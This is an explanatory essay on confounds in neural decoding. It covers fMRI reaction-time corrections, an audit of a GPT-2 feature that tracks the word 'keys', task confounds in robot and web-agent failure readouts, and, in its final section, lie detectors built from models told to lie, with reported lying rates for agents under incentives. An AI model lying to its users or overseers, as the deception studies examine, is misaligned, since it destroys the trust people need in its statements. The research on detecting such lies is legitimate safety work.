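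Suppose ten people find rule A harder and ten find rule B harder. Suppose a brain region also responds to difficulty, so its activity is one standard deviation higher under the rule each person finds harder. The difference in activity between rule A and rule B is then +1 for ten people and −1 for the other ten, which averages to zero. But a decoder trained on any one person's data would identify the rule on about 69% of that person's trials, so the average accuracy is also about 69%. Adding participants would only make this result more statistically significant.

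The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *fMRI*, illustrates the point with an example in which people imagine apples and bananas. Some may find apples easier to imagine because they ate one for breakfast, while others find bananas easier. Activity in a region that responds to concentration would then differ between the two fruits within each person, and a researcher could mistakenly conclude that the region represents fruit.

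Reaction time is a plausible source of such differences. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* explains that the blood-oxygen response often grows with the duration of stimulation, so a condition that takes people longer can produce more signal even if it engages the same processes. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies, only 9% of which had explicitly modelled reaction time.

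Later work suggests that activity related to reaction time is widespread and differs in direction between people. Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, studied 50 people making perceptual decisions. With a separate model for each person, they predicted reaction time from 90% of brain regions, compared with 12% in a group-level analysis. In many regions, slower responses went with more activity in some people and less in others.

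Interpretability researchers would run the same risk if they trained a separate readout on each of several language models and averaged the accuracies. One model might fail more often under condition A and another under condition B. Failure rates could then look balanced across the models even though each readout relied on failure.

### Regressing out reaction time

In a conventional analysis, a researcher can control for reaction time by adding it as another predictor of brain activity, much as an ANOVA can include the outcome. Decoding works in the opposite direction, predicting the rule from brain activity. Adding reaction time to the decoder's inputs would let it use the confound to predict the rule, which would tend to raise its accuracy.

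Todd and colleagues instead removed reaction time from the brain data before decoding. For each voxel, they fitted a linear regression:

activity = intercept + slope × reaction time + remainder

The fit uses the intercept and slope that minimise the sum of the squared remainders. The decoder then receives only these remainders, or residuals. Statisticians call this residualising, and neuroscientists often call it confound regression. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, note that Todd and colleagues applied it twice, first to the scanner's time series and then to the activity estimates for individual trials.

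The decoding results disappeared when reaction time was removed, so the evidence for rule representations in these scans had depended on activity that correlated with reaction time. Todd and colleagues asked how many earlier reports of decoded rules might have the same explanation, or a similar one involving difficulty. In a passage that Neuroskeptic quotes, they limit their concern to claims of the form "Brain region A represents information X" and accept claims that a region can predict a behaviour.

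Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, tested the concern on their own data. They agreed that decoding is sensitive to differences within individuals that would cancel out in a conventional analysis. But when they removed reaction time in either of two ways, the effect on rule decoding was negligible. Snoek and colleagues describe one approach, which includes both the condition and reaction time in a model of the scanner's time series and passes only the condition's estimated effects to the decoder.

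The two results are compatible. Reaction time can explain rule decoding only if it differs between rules within individuals and activity in the decoded regions varies with it, and either condition can hold in one dataset but not another. Later studies have still found rule or task information after the correction. In *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks*, for example, differences in reaction time explained no unique variance in the differences between brain patterns, and including them did not change the main findings.

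Researchers who compare decoding before and after the correction risk the error that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues described if they check only whether decoding is still significant afterwards. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* avoided this by repeating the decoding with reaction time regressed out and testing whether the two sets of accuracies differed. It also applied the correction within each participant, whether or not reaction times differed across the group, because a group-level check would miss the differences that Todd and colleagues had found.

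### How much real signal the regression removes

Snoek and colleagues divide the information that a decoder can use into two parts. The true signal is the variation in the brain data that is related to the rule but not to the confound, here reaction time, and the confounded signal is the variation related to both. Regressing out reaction time removes the confounded signal whatever its origin. Because the rule and reaction time are correlated, even a voxel that responds only to the rule loses some of its rule-related variation.

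Regressing out reaction time removes a share *r*² of the variance in a voxel that encodes only the rule, where *r* is the correlation between rule and reaction time. In LLaMA-3.1-8B's slot-machine games, the corresponding *r*² between betting rule and bankruptcy is the 56% overlap from the ANOVA.

For reaction time within one person, the overlap is likely to be much smaller. If someone is 50 milliseconds slower under rule A, and their reaction times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds under each rule, then *r*² is about 0.015, so a voxel that encoded only the rule would lose about 1.5% of its variance. Yet someone who saw only these reaction times could guess the rule correctly on about 55% of trials, which would be statistically significant with enough trials and participants.

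If the overlap in Todd and colleagues' data was anywhere near this small, the regression cannot have removed a strong rule signal that was unrelated to reaction time. The activity that made the rule decodable must then have varied with reaction time from trial to trial. Regression gives the same result whether effort drove this activity or the activity was part of applying the rule and determined how long the response took.

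### How matching can inflate accuracy

The main alternative to regression is counterbalancing, or matching, which means arranging the data so that the confound no longer varies with the condition. Researchers prefer to do this in advance, for example by choosing pictures of faces and houses with the same average brightness. They cannot match reaction times in advance, because they learn them only after the scan, but they can then discard trials until the remaining ones have similar reaction times under both rules.

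Matching groups after data collection discards data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength, which would exclude a large part of the sample at both ends of the range. The decoder would then learn from a smaller, unusual sample.

Snoek and colleagues found a further problem when they compared matching with regression. They trained decoders to predict gender from grey matter in brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. The confound was brain size, since men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger on average. A decoder might detect only brain size, while a researcher studying gender differences would want to find local differences in structure. Because gender and brain size correlate strongly (about 0.63 in earlier work), they expected a successful correction to lower accuracy, but not below chance.

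Matching did not lower accuracy. In simulations where they knew the amount of true signal, matching also gave higher accuracy than it should have. They traced this to the discarded people, who tended to be hard to classify or, in the words of the 2019 journal version, "would be wrongly classified". Among the people who remained, brain features correlated more strongly with gender than in the full sample.

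For example, suppose 80% of men have large brains and 80% of women have small ones. A decoder uses a brain measurement that averages 0.4 in large-brained men, 1.6 in small-brained men, −0.4 in small-brained women and −1.6 in large-brained women, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Across the whole sample, this measurement is uncorrelated with brain size, so regressing out brain size would not change it. If the decoder classifies everyone above zero as a man and everyone else as a woman, it is right 71% of the time.

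Matching on brain size keeps equal numbers of people from all four groups, so it discards three quarters of the large-brained men and small-brained women, whose measurements lie closest to zero. Accuracy rises to 80%, although the decoder and each person's measurement are unchanged. The 80% is correct for the matched sample, but it overstates how well the measurement predicts gender in the population the sample came from.

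Similarly, a readout from a language model may be more accurate on runs matched for success than on ordinary runs. This effect would be separate from the bias caused by selecting on a post-treatment variable.

### How regression can push accuracy below chance

Regression on the whole dataset had the opposite bias, lowering accuracy too far and in some cases significantly below chance. A decoder with no information should be right about half the time when the two classes are equally common, so accuracy reliably below half suggests an artefact.

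The cause lies in cross-validation, the usual way to test a decoder. Researchers divide the data into parts called folds, train the decoder on all but one fold, test it on the one they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. If they run the regression on the whole dataset first, the folds are no longer independent, because the test data help determine the correction they apply to the training data.

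The extreme case is a confound that coincides perfectly with gender. Regressing it out subtracts the men's average from every man and the women's average from every woman, so both groups average exactly zero on every voxel. If we hold out one of 100 women, and her value on some voxel is 3, the other 99 women average about −0.03 on that voxel, while the men still average zero. She is therefore closer to the men's average than to the remaining women's, and a decoder that picks the nearer average will classify her as a man. The same happens to every other person (unless their values are all exactly zero), so the decoder's accuracy is 0%.

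A weaker confound has a weaker effect of the same kind. In a sample of 217 people, a voxel unrelated to gender will still correlate with it by accident, with a typical size of about 0.068. If brain size correlates with gender at 0.63, regressing brain size out of the whole dataset shrinks that typical size to about 0.053. An accidental pattern in the training folds would normally be as likely to continue in the test fold as to reverse. When the correlation over the whole dataset is smaller than chance would produce, the pattern has to reverse more often than it continues. Snoek and colleagues found in their simulations that the spread of these correlations predicted how far accuracy fell below chance.

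Their remedy is to repeat the regression inside every fold, estimating the intercept and slope from the training data alone and using them to correct both the training and test data. In the extreme case above, the remaining men and women would each average exactly zero, so the decoder would have nothing to learn and would be right half the time. With the real scans, fold-wise regression gave accuracies above chance, and it also removed the negative bias in the simulations.

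In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More and colleagues later compared the two kinds of regression for predicting sex from brain scans. Both removed linear confounding, but the fold-wise version gave accuracies closer to those on data from outside the sample. When the new data differed from the training data in general makeup or in the confound, the four correction procedures they tested had mixed results.

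Neither version removes a nonlinear relationship. If a voxel is most active at medium reaction times, the fitted line may have a slope near zero, and removing it would leave the voxel's activity almost unchanged. A decoder flexible enough to use that pattern would still have access to reaction time.

### Reaction time as part of the signal

Neuroscientists now have a reasonable default method for correcting for a confound. They check for it within each participant, since a confound that is balanced across the group can still be present in individuals, and if they use regression, they fit it inside each cross-validation fold. *Family lexicon* removes the effect of name length in this way from a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, and the same steps would work on a language model's activations. Woolgar and colleagues also argued that researchers should not return to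 a less sensitive analysis just because ruling out confounds takes extra work.

Whether to remove reaction time depends on what the researcher thinks it measures. Mumford, Bissett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The response time paradox in functional magnetic resonance imaging analyses* that cognitive psychologists often treat response times as their main signal of interest, while fMRI researchers often ignore them.

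Kim, Carp and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth*, worked with the theory that part of the frontal cortex detects conflict between possible responses in tasks with distracting information, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. According to this theory, reaction time indicates the amount of conflict on a trial more precisely than the experimenter's division into easy and hard trials does. Activity in this region should therefore be the same on easy and hard trials that take equally long. When Kim and colleagues controlled for reaction time, the difference in activity between conditions did vanish, which supported the view that the region detects conflict.

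Todd and colleagues found a similar statistical result and took it as a reason to doubt that the prefrontal cortex represented rules. Both interpretations are defensible because Todd and colleagues studied the identity of the rule, which reaction time does not define, while Kim and colleagues studied conflict, which reaction time measures under their theory.

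## A failure feature in GPT-2 that tracks particular words

Todd and colleagues suspected that a comparison between two conditions had picked up a difference in outcome. Conversely, a researcher who compares a model's failures with its successes to learn what happens inside the model when it fails can mistakenly pick up a feature of the prompt.

This happened in a May 2026 audit of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The auditor looked for SAE features that differ between failed and successful attempts at a simple sentence-completion task. The feature with the largest difference responded to the word "keys".

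### Two names and eight objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because the missing name belongs to the person who receives the drink. They traced the model's answer to 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress attention to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

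The auditor generated 300 prompts of this type, in which one of eight objects changes hands, and let GPT-2 Small continue each prompt with its most probable text. The right name counted as a success. The model succeeded on 239 and failed on 61, an accuracy of 79.7%.

That looks poor beside the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, but they counted a prompt as a success whenever the model gave Mary a higher probability than John. The correct name had an average probability of 49%, which leaves about half for John and every other word in the vocabulary. If "the" is the most probable word and Mary comes second, the prompt succeeds on their measure but fails in the audit.

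### How well the features predicted failure

The auditor passed each token's activation at layer 8 (768 numbers) through a public SAE with 24,576 features. Each feature's score for a prompt was its average activation over the last three tokens. The auditor then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average scores for failures and successes, divided by the standard deviation within the two groups.

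A *d* of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, and 105 features exceeded it in one direction or the other. Feature 17,491 had the largest *d*, at 2.93. It averaged 10.3 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

The auditor also trained logistic regressions, a standard kind of linear readout, to predict failure, and tested them by cross-validation:

| Input to the readout | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
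| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activation (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

All the SAE features together predicted failure only about as well as the raw activation did. The scores for the top 20 and top 100 features may be slightly too high, because the auditor seems to have ranked the features on all 300 prompts, including those later used for testing.

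### The word "keys"

Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE features, describes feature 17,491 as "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts". Cryptography has no obvious place in a sentence about Mary and John, but one of the eight objects was "the keys". When the auditor sorted the prompts by object, the feature was active on the keys prompts and almost silent on the rest. The failures had a similar pattern:

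| Object | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 42 | 3 | 93.3% |
| The other seven | 19 | 236 | 7.5% |

These counts are enough to reproduce the feature's performance as a predictor of failure without looking inside the model. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" catches 42 of the 61 failures (68.9%) and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes (1.3%), so its AUC is (1 + 0.689 − 0.013) / 2 = 0.838. Whether the prompt contains "keys" has a Cohen's *d* of 2.91. Both figures are nearly the same as the feature's own, which were 0.839 and 2.93.

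The other leading features probably carry the same information. The top ten have *d* values between 2.66 and 2.93, and a readout using all ten does no better than one using only the first. A feature that fired equally on every keys prompt and never elsewhere would have an average activation 55 times as high on failures as on successes. For the top ten, this ratio ranges from about 44 to 77.

This would also explain why the top feature changed when the auditor repeated the analysis with other random seeds. In each of the five sets of 300 prompts, the model failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. Features 7,536 (twice), 10,960 and 19,149 ranked first in the other four, and all three had been in the original top five. If they all respond to "keys", small differences between the prompt sets would be enough to change their ranking.

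The raw activation must contain information beyond whether the prompt includes "keys", because that word alone cannot give an AUC of 0.929. Even a readout that perfectly separated the keys prompts from the rest would need an AUC of about 0.80 on the rest to reach 0.929 overall. Some of this additional information could also be about wording, since failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from 0% to 16.2%.

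The auditor attributes the eight objects to the original lists and warns that published accuracies for this task may hide similar differences. The warning may not apply to the original prompts, because every template in Wang and colleagues' list that mentions an object puts "a" before it, which would be ungrammatical with a plural such as "keys".

### Comparing prompts with the same wording

Feature 17,491 cannot predict failure among the 255 prompts about other objects because it is almost always zero there. Five features still differed significantly between failures and successes on those prompts, compared with 146 in the full set, and the largest *d* fell to about 1.40.

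If the feature is exactly zero on all other prompts, the published averages imply that it averaged about 14.9 on the 42 keys prompts that failed and 14.5 on the three that succeeded. The 56-fold gap in the full set almost disappears within the keys prompts, although three successes are too few to rule out a real difference.

The same check matters for features more active on successes. Feature 10,036, which Neuronpedia associates with granting or offering things, averaged 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures. The auditor tentatively read this as a sign that the model was handling the transfer correctly. But the averages would be the same if the feature were unrelated to failure and averaged 0.47 on keys prompts and 2.78 on all others. The difference was not significant after the auditor excluded the keys prompts, although the remaining prompts included only 19 failures.

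### Removing the feature

The auditor's first theory was that the concept of a cryptographic key interfered with the model's choice between the two names. To test this, the auditor subtracted the feature's contribution from the activation at every token of the 45 prompts in which the object was keys. If the feature had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the model's 92.5% on other objects. Instead, the number of correct answers fell from three to two.

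The edit came early enough to affect the output, since the main heads that copy the name to the output are in layers 9 and 10. But the edit removed only one of several features that seem to represent the same word. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on this task can split one yes-or-no attribute into ten or more features. Deleting all the features that respond to "keys" would be a stronger test.

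The auditor concluded that feature 17,491 is not a sufficient cause of failure at this layer. But deleting a feature tests whether the failures depend on it. Testing sufficiency would mean adding the feature to prompts about a drink and checking whether the model starts to fail, which none of the audit's controls did.

GPT-2 Small may fail on the keys prompts simply because "the" is a natural continuation of "John gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house" or "the keys to the car". The model would then fail without confusing Mary and John. The auditor released the model's answers, so anyone could check how many of the 42 failures were "the" and how many were the wrong name.

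### Why comparing outcomes found a word

Whatever the exact mechanism, the word "keys" activates the feature and also makes failure more likely. The feature and the failures are therefore correlated even if neither affects the other, like the missing salt and the burnt dinners in the cookery school. Here, though, the experimenter chose the common cause and can easily see it.

The prompt determines every feature's activation in the audit, because the auditor measured activations before the model had answered, and GPT-2 Small computes the same activations each time it reads the same prompt. It is more useful to distinguish features by how far they generalise. A feature that detects trouble in telling the two names apart would be active across many wordings, so it would help to predict failure on new prompts. If the feature only detects "keys", it predicts failure only in sentences where that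 word causes it.

Researchers can hold the prompt fixed by randomly sampling several answers to the same question, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They must then read the activations from the generated text, because those on the prompt are identical in every sample. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with logic puzzles and Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. A readout on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, taken from samples that had not yet stated an answer, predicted with an AUC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right.

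On a further 1,164 questions, however, simple facts about the question, combined with the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, predicted success about as well as the readout. The readout might therefore have been detecting only hard questions. To test this, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and the readout scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The question's difficulty and wording cannot explain this result. But much of the information may be in the visible text, because a language model that Kirin trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well.

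### Prompts that would separate the word from the failure

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes 3,000 prompts for the same name-completion task, with 100 prompts for each combination of 15 sentence templates and two name orders. To study "keys", a researcher would add the object as a third factor, so that every object appears in each sentence with the same names and template. Differences between objects could then not come from the names or the template.

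This would show how much the word changes the activation and the failure rate. Finding out whether a feature tracks failure apart from the word would also require enough successes with "keys" and enough failures without it. The audit had 3 such successes and 19 such failures. The word explains 58% of the variance in failure, about the same overlap as between betting rule and bankruptcy in LLaMA's slot-machine games. The standard error of the interaction would be 0.64 error SDs.

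At the audit's failure rates, getting 100 prompts in each of the two small groups would take about 1,500 prompts with "keys" and 1,340 without, and would reduce the standard error to 0.15. The original analysis of 300 prompts took about 20 minutes on a laptop, so the larger one might take around three hours.

With a larger set of prompts, the model's behavior would still determine which ones fail, and the few keys prompts that succeed might be unusual in some other way. Changing the wording to alter the failure rate would be better. If "keys to the" is the problem, GPT-2 Small should do much better on "When Mary and John found the keys at the store, John gave them to", which still contains "keys". It might fail on "John gave the answer to", since "the answer to the question" is just as familiar a phrase.

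The set should also include failures of a different kind. Wang and colleagues describe a method that discards any repeated name, so the model should be less accurate when a sentence also mentions Mary twice, whatever the object is.

A feature that tracks the word "keys" would be active on the sentence with "found the keys" even when the model answers correctly, and inactive on failures without "keys". A general failure feature would do the reverse. The researcher would have to record each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, because the audit's average over the last three tokens would miss "keys" in the rewritten sentence. In "John gave the keys to", the last three tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the audit's average included the feature's value on the word itself.

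Readouts for failure need a similar test. The audit's cross-validation allowed prompts about the same object in both the training and test sets, so a readout could improve its score by learning that "keys" means failure. Training it on seven objects and testing it on the eighth would prevent this.

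## Success and failure features in robot policies and web agents

The feature that best predicted failure in the GPT-2 audit responded to a word in the prompt. In robotics, the task can be a similar confounder. If a robot nearly always fails at one task, any feature specific to that task will also predict failure.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) looked for features of success and failure in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy. A policy is a program that chooses a robot's next movement, and a VLA policy is a language model adapted to do this. At every step it receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a small movement of the arm and gripper.

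OpenVLA attempted each of ten simulated household tasks from 50 starting arrangements. A run failed if the robot had not finished within 520 steps. Of the 500 runs, 258 (51.6%) succeeded. The success rate was 80% for putting a book in a desk caddy, 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove, and between 36% and 76% for the other eight tasks.

### Ranking features by success rate

Rogers and colleagues averaged OpenVLA's activations over the image tokens at layer 0 and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the result. They then averaged each feature over every stretch of 40 steps and took the highest average as the run's score. Finally, they counted the successes among the 30 runs with the highest scores for that feature. These are the ten most extreme features:

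| Feature | Successes in top 30 runs | Tasks those runs came from |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 (3.33%) | 4 |
| 850, 35 and 467 | 1 each (3.33%) | 1 each |
| 685 | 2 (6.67%) | 5 |
| 1578 | 28 (93.33%) | 3 |
| 748 and 132 | 27 each (90%) | 1 each |
| 1671 | 26 (86.67%) | 2 |
| 1528 | 26 (86.67%) | 1 |

For six of the ten features, all the top runs come from a single task. This is the hardest task (the two moka pots) for features 850, 35 and 467, and the easiest (the book) for features 748 and 132.

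If a feature is strongest whenever two moka pots are in view, regardless of what the robot does with them, its top 30 runs will be an arbitrary 30 of the 50 moka-pot runs. About 12% of those 30 will be successes, compared with 51.6% of all runs, so the feature will look like a strong failure feature.

The three moka-pot features did somewhat better than this, with one success in 30 where chance would give three or four. But 30 runs drawn at random from those 50 would contain at most one success about 3% of the time. If roughly 95 of the SAE's 2,048 features were strongest on the moka pots, about three would show a result this extreme by chance. The two book features are similar, since 30 book runs drawn at random would include 27 or more successes about 4% of the time.

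Feature 480 is harder to dismiss because its top runs span four tasks, including the task with two moka pots, one with a single moka pot (62% success) and one with a mug and a microwave (36%). If the 30 runs came equally from these three tasks, chance would give 11 successes. If nearly all came from the task with two moka pots, chance would give about four. Rogers and colleagues don't report how many runs came from each task, so the strength of this evidence is unclear.

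Taking activations from layer 0, the start of the language model, may have made task-specific features more likely, because the image tokens there probably still represent mostly what the camera sees. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that even features from deep inside robot policies mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, which limits how well failure readouts transfer between tasks.

### Comparing runs of the same task

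Task identity can inflate a readout's score as well as a feature's rank. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that a language-model agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because all of a task's runs get the same score.

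An AUC compares every failure with every success, so it splits exactly into two parts:

pooled AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × between-task AUC

Here *w* is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, which also separate runs by different models, *w* was below 0.07%. A score based only on past failure rates reached a pooled AUC of 0.945 on one large collection. Readouts trained on the hidden states of two coding models averaged AUCs of 0.509 and 0.513 within tasks during the first ten turns. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same drop in mathematical reasoning, where a readout applied after four tokens had an AUC of 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them.

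For the robot, the published success rates give a *w* of 8.6%. They also imply that knowing only the task would predict failure with an AUC of 0.70. Rogers and colleagues trained readouts to predict failure from the activations so far, and report an AUC of 0.68 for the first 80 steps. The early readouts do not seem to have predicted failure any better than the task alone would, though their test set of 95 runs may have had a slightly different mix of tasks.

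The 500 runs are enough to check this for each feature by comparing its scores on failed and successful runs of the same task, then combining the results across the ten tasks. The AUC of a feature that only detects the moka pots would fall to 0.50. With these counts, the standard error for a feature unrelated to failure would be about 0.03, so a true within-task AUC of 0.58 would usually be detectable if only one feature were tested. For the moka-pot task alone, which has six successes, the standard error would be 0.13.

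Runs of the same task still differ in where the objects start, and some arrangements may be harder than others. Rogers and colleagues have data that would remove this difference too. They restored the simulator to saved moments in failed runs and let the policy continue several times from each, with some randomness in its choices. When some continuations from the same moment succeeded and others failed, they had all started with the same task, object positions and history.

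### When the feature rises

A feature's timing gives different information from its rank. A feature that responds to the moka pots themselves should be active from the first image. Feature 480 starts low, rises sharply partway through the run and stays high, so it probably does more than identify the task.

Rogers and colleagues located the strongest sustained rise in each run and looked at what the robot was doing. In the three failed moka-pot runs where feature 480 was strongest, the robot had reached the middle pot and stayed in contact with it without moving it to the stove. The feature then remained high while the robot stood nearly still. It therefore rises well before the recorded failure, but that is a weak test because failure is recorded only at the 520-step deadline. The feature seems to rise at about the same time as the robot gets stuck, or slightly later.

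A better reference point is the moment when the run can no longer be saved. Rogers and colleagues estimated it by running four continuations from each saved moment in the restored simulations. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested moment from which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. With four continuations, this means that none succeeded. The measure is coarse, because if the true chance were 25%, all four would still fail about a third of the time.

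Before this point, the readout based on SAE features had an AUC of 0.71, again about the same as predicting from the task alone. Most sudden jumps in the predicted chance of failure (83%) came when the estimated chance of success had already fallen to 10% or less. Rogers and colleagues measured this timing for the combined readout but not for individual features, so it is unknown whether feature 480 usually rises before or after the point of no return.

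Even an early rise in a feature would not show that it causes failure. Suppose a feature equals 1 whenever the gripper is next to a pot. A successful run might pass through that position in ten steps, so its highest 40-step average would be 0.25. If the robot got stuck there for 100 steps, the highest average would be 1. The feature would look like a failure feature, even within one task, when it only tracks the gripper's position. Comparing the runs at the point when the gripper first reaches the pot would reveal this.

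Run length creates a more general bias. Failed runs always last 520 steps, while successful ones stop early, so a feature has more chances to reach a high maximum in a failed run. If a feature fluctuated at random, its maximum would be higher in a 520-step failure than in a 260-step success about two times in three. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* also compares each feature's maximum in successful and failed robot runs, so it has the same problem if its failed runs are longer.

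A simpler explanation for the success features is that they can predict success by registering progress through the task. Rogers and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe what the robot was doing when each feature rose. For feature 1578, it was carrying an object to the basket, and for feature 132, it was putting the book in the caddy and letting go. A robot that gets this far has nearly finished. The model also classified how each behaviour related to the outcome. Of twelve combinations of feature and task, it classed nine as ordinary progress, one as unclear, and two as early indicators of failure, which were feature 480 in the two moka-pot tasks.

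Rogers and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may point to candidate causes, but conclude that the features are "better interpreted as markers of successful or failed outcomes rather than their causes". They did not edit any feature to test whether the robot's behaviour would change.

### Editing a robot's features

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did edit features and guarded against several of the problems above. They named each feature after something the simulator records, such as the gripper being about to close. On OpenVLA, they kept a name only if it still fitted in runs from new starting arrangements and in a held-out task. This makes it hard to mistake a feature tied to one scene for a general one.

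They report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features were general. They attribute this partly to averaging all of an image's tokens before training the SAE, and they trained theirs on each token separately. Rogers and colleagues also averaged over image tokens, which may help explain why so many of their features belong to one task.

To test whether OpenVLA used the features, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in the direction the feature was named for rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random vectors of the same size raised it by no more than 8 percentage points. In another policy, π0.5, the same edit moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. One feature cut the share of steps in its named direction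 from 36% to 6%.

These edits show that the features influence movement, but not that any feature causes failure, since Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether changing one would make a failing run succeed. Their failure alarm, which combines many named features, seems to detect more than a run's length. It went off a median of 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 for a rule that flags a run once it has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones.

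### Web agents that invent page elements

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites by choosing actions such as clicking or typing. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the actions available on each page and told it to choose one. In 300 episodes on live websites, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. It often tried to use a search box that the page did not have.

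Aghzal and colleagues compared activations for invented and valid choices. A linear readout at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted an invented choice with an AUC of 0.80. They tested the readout on whole episodes held out of the training data, so it could not rely on recognising an episode. But it could still learn which kinds of page, such as those without a search box, lead to invented choices. The page would then be a confounder, like the robot's task.

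The readout's direction did affect behaviour. Steering along it just as the model began to identify the page element corrected 85% of invented choices and spoiled 7% of valid ones. The same steering corrected only 58% when Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list, so the direction depends partly on how the list is written.

One study used patching to find which part of the prompt mattered when the invented choice began with "Search". It added noise to one part of the prompt, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Noise in the action list lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.325, compared with 0.672 when the noise was in the task description. Restoring the activation at layer 27 recovered up to 0.36 of the probability lost to noise in the action list.

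So the action list matters, but the recovery is weak evidence of where the model makes the choice. Layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers, and the largest recovery seems to come from the position where the model was about to write the word. Restoring the last layer at that position restores the output almost by definition. Restoring only the attention output or only the feed-forward output of any one layer recovered at most 0.075.

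Aghzal and colleagues also passed the layer 27 activations through a public SAE with 131,072 features and listed the ten whose average activation differed most between invented and valid choices. They described each feature by the word it most promotes in the model's output. Most of these words were unrelated to searching or any other behaviour the researchers had observed.

They suggest that an SAE trained on ordinary text may lack features for concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment. The comparison may also be part of the problem, because invented and valid choices came from different websites, tasks and histories, so the largest differences could reflect page content. Ranking by raw difference also favours features with large values, whereas the GPT-2 audit divided the difference by the spread. The word a feature makes more likely may not reveal what activates the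 feature.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matched pairs by removing the model's valid choice from the list and rerunning the model. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases, and by the next step the two runs were usually on different pages or doing different things, so they concluded that the pairs were unsuitable for patching. The first step may still be useful because the page is identical in both runs and only one item is missing from the list. In the other 62% of cases, the model picked another valid action, so these runs would show how much of any change in a feature comes from the missing item alone.

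## Lie detectors that may track the instruction to lie

To build a lie detector from a language model's activations, researchers need examples of the model lying. The easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. The instruction is then the manipulated condition and lying is the outcome, and the two nearly always occur together because models usually follow instructions. A detector trained on these examples may respond to the instruction instead of the lie.

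A detector that tracks the instruction to lie would fail at its main purpose, which is to catch a model that lies without being asked. Most researchers in this field count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false.

### Four combinations of instruction and lying

A model can lie or tell the truth, with or without an instruction to lie. Most common kinds of training data leave two of these four cells empty or nearly empty:

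| Training data | Told to lie, lies | Told to lie, truthful | Not told, lies | Not told, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same true statement under an honest and a deceptive prompt | empty | filled | empty | filled |
| The model's own answers when told to lie or to be honest | filled | nearly empty | nearly empty | filled |
| True and false replies to the same scenario | empty | empty | filled | filled |
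| True and false answers, with and without an instruction to answer wrongly | filled | filled | filled | filled |

Lies on request and ordinary honest answers are easy to collect. Honest answers from a model told to lie, and lies from a model not told to, are harder to collect, and models differ a lot in how often they produce either. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents that only had an incentive to lie with agents whose prompt also told them to. In a low-trust setting, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9.4% of the time with the incentive alone and 87.5% with the instruction added. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53.1% and 85.9%.

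Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the label "told to lie" matches the label "lied". If half the runs have the instruction,

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate without the instruction) + lying rate with it]

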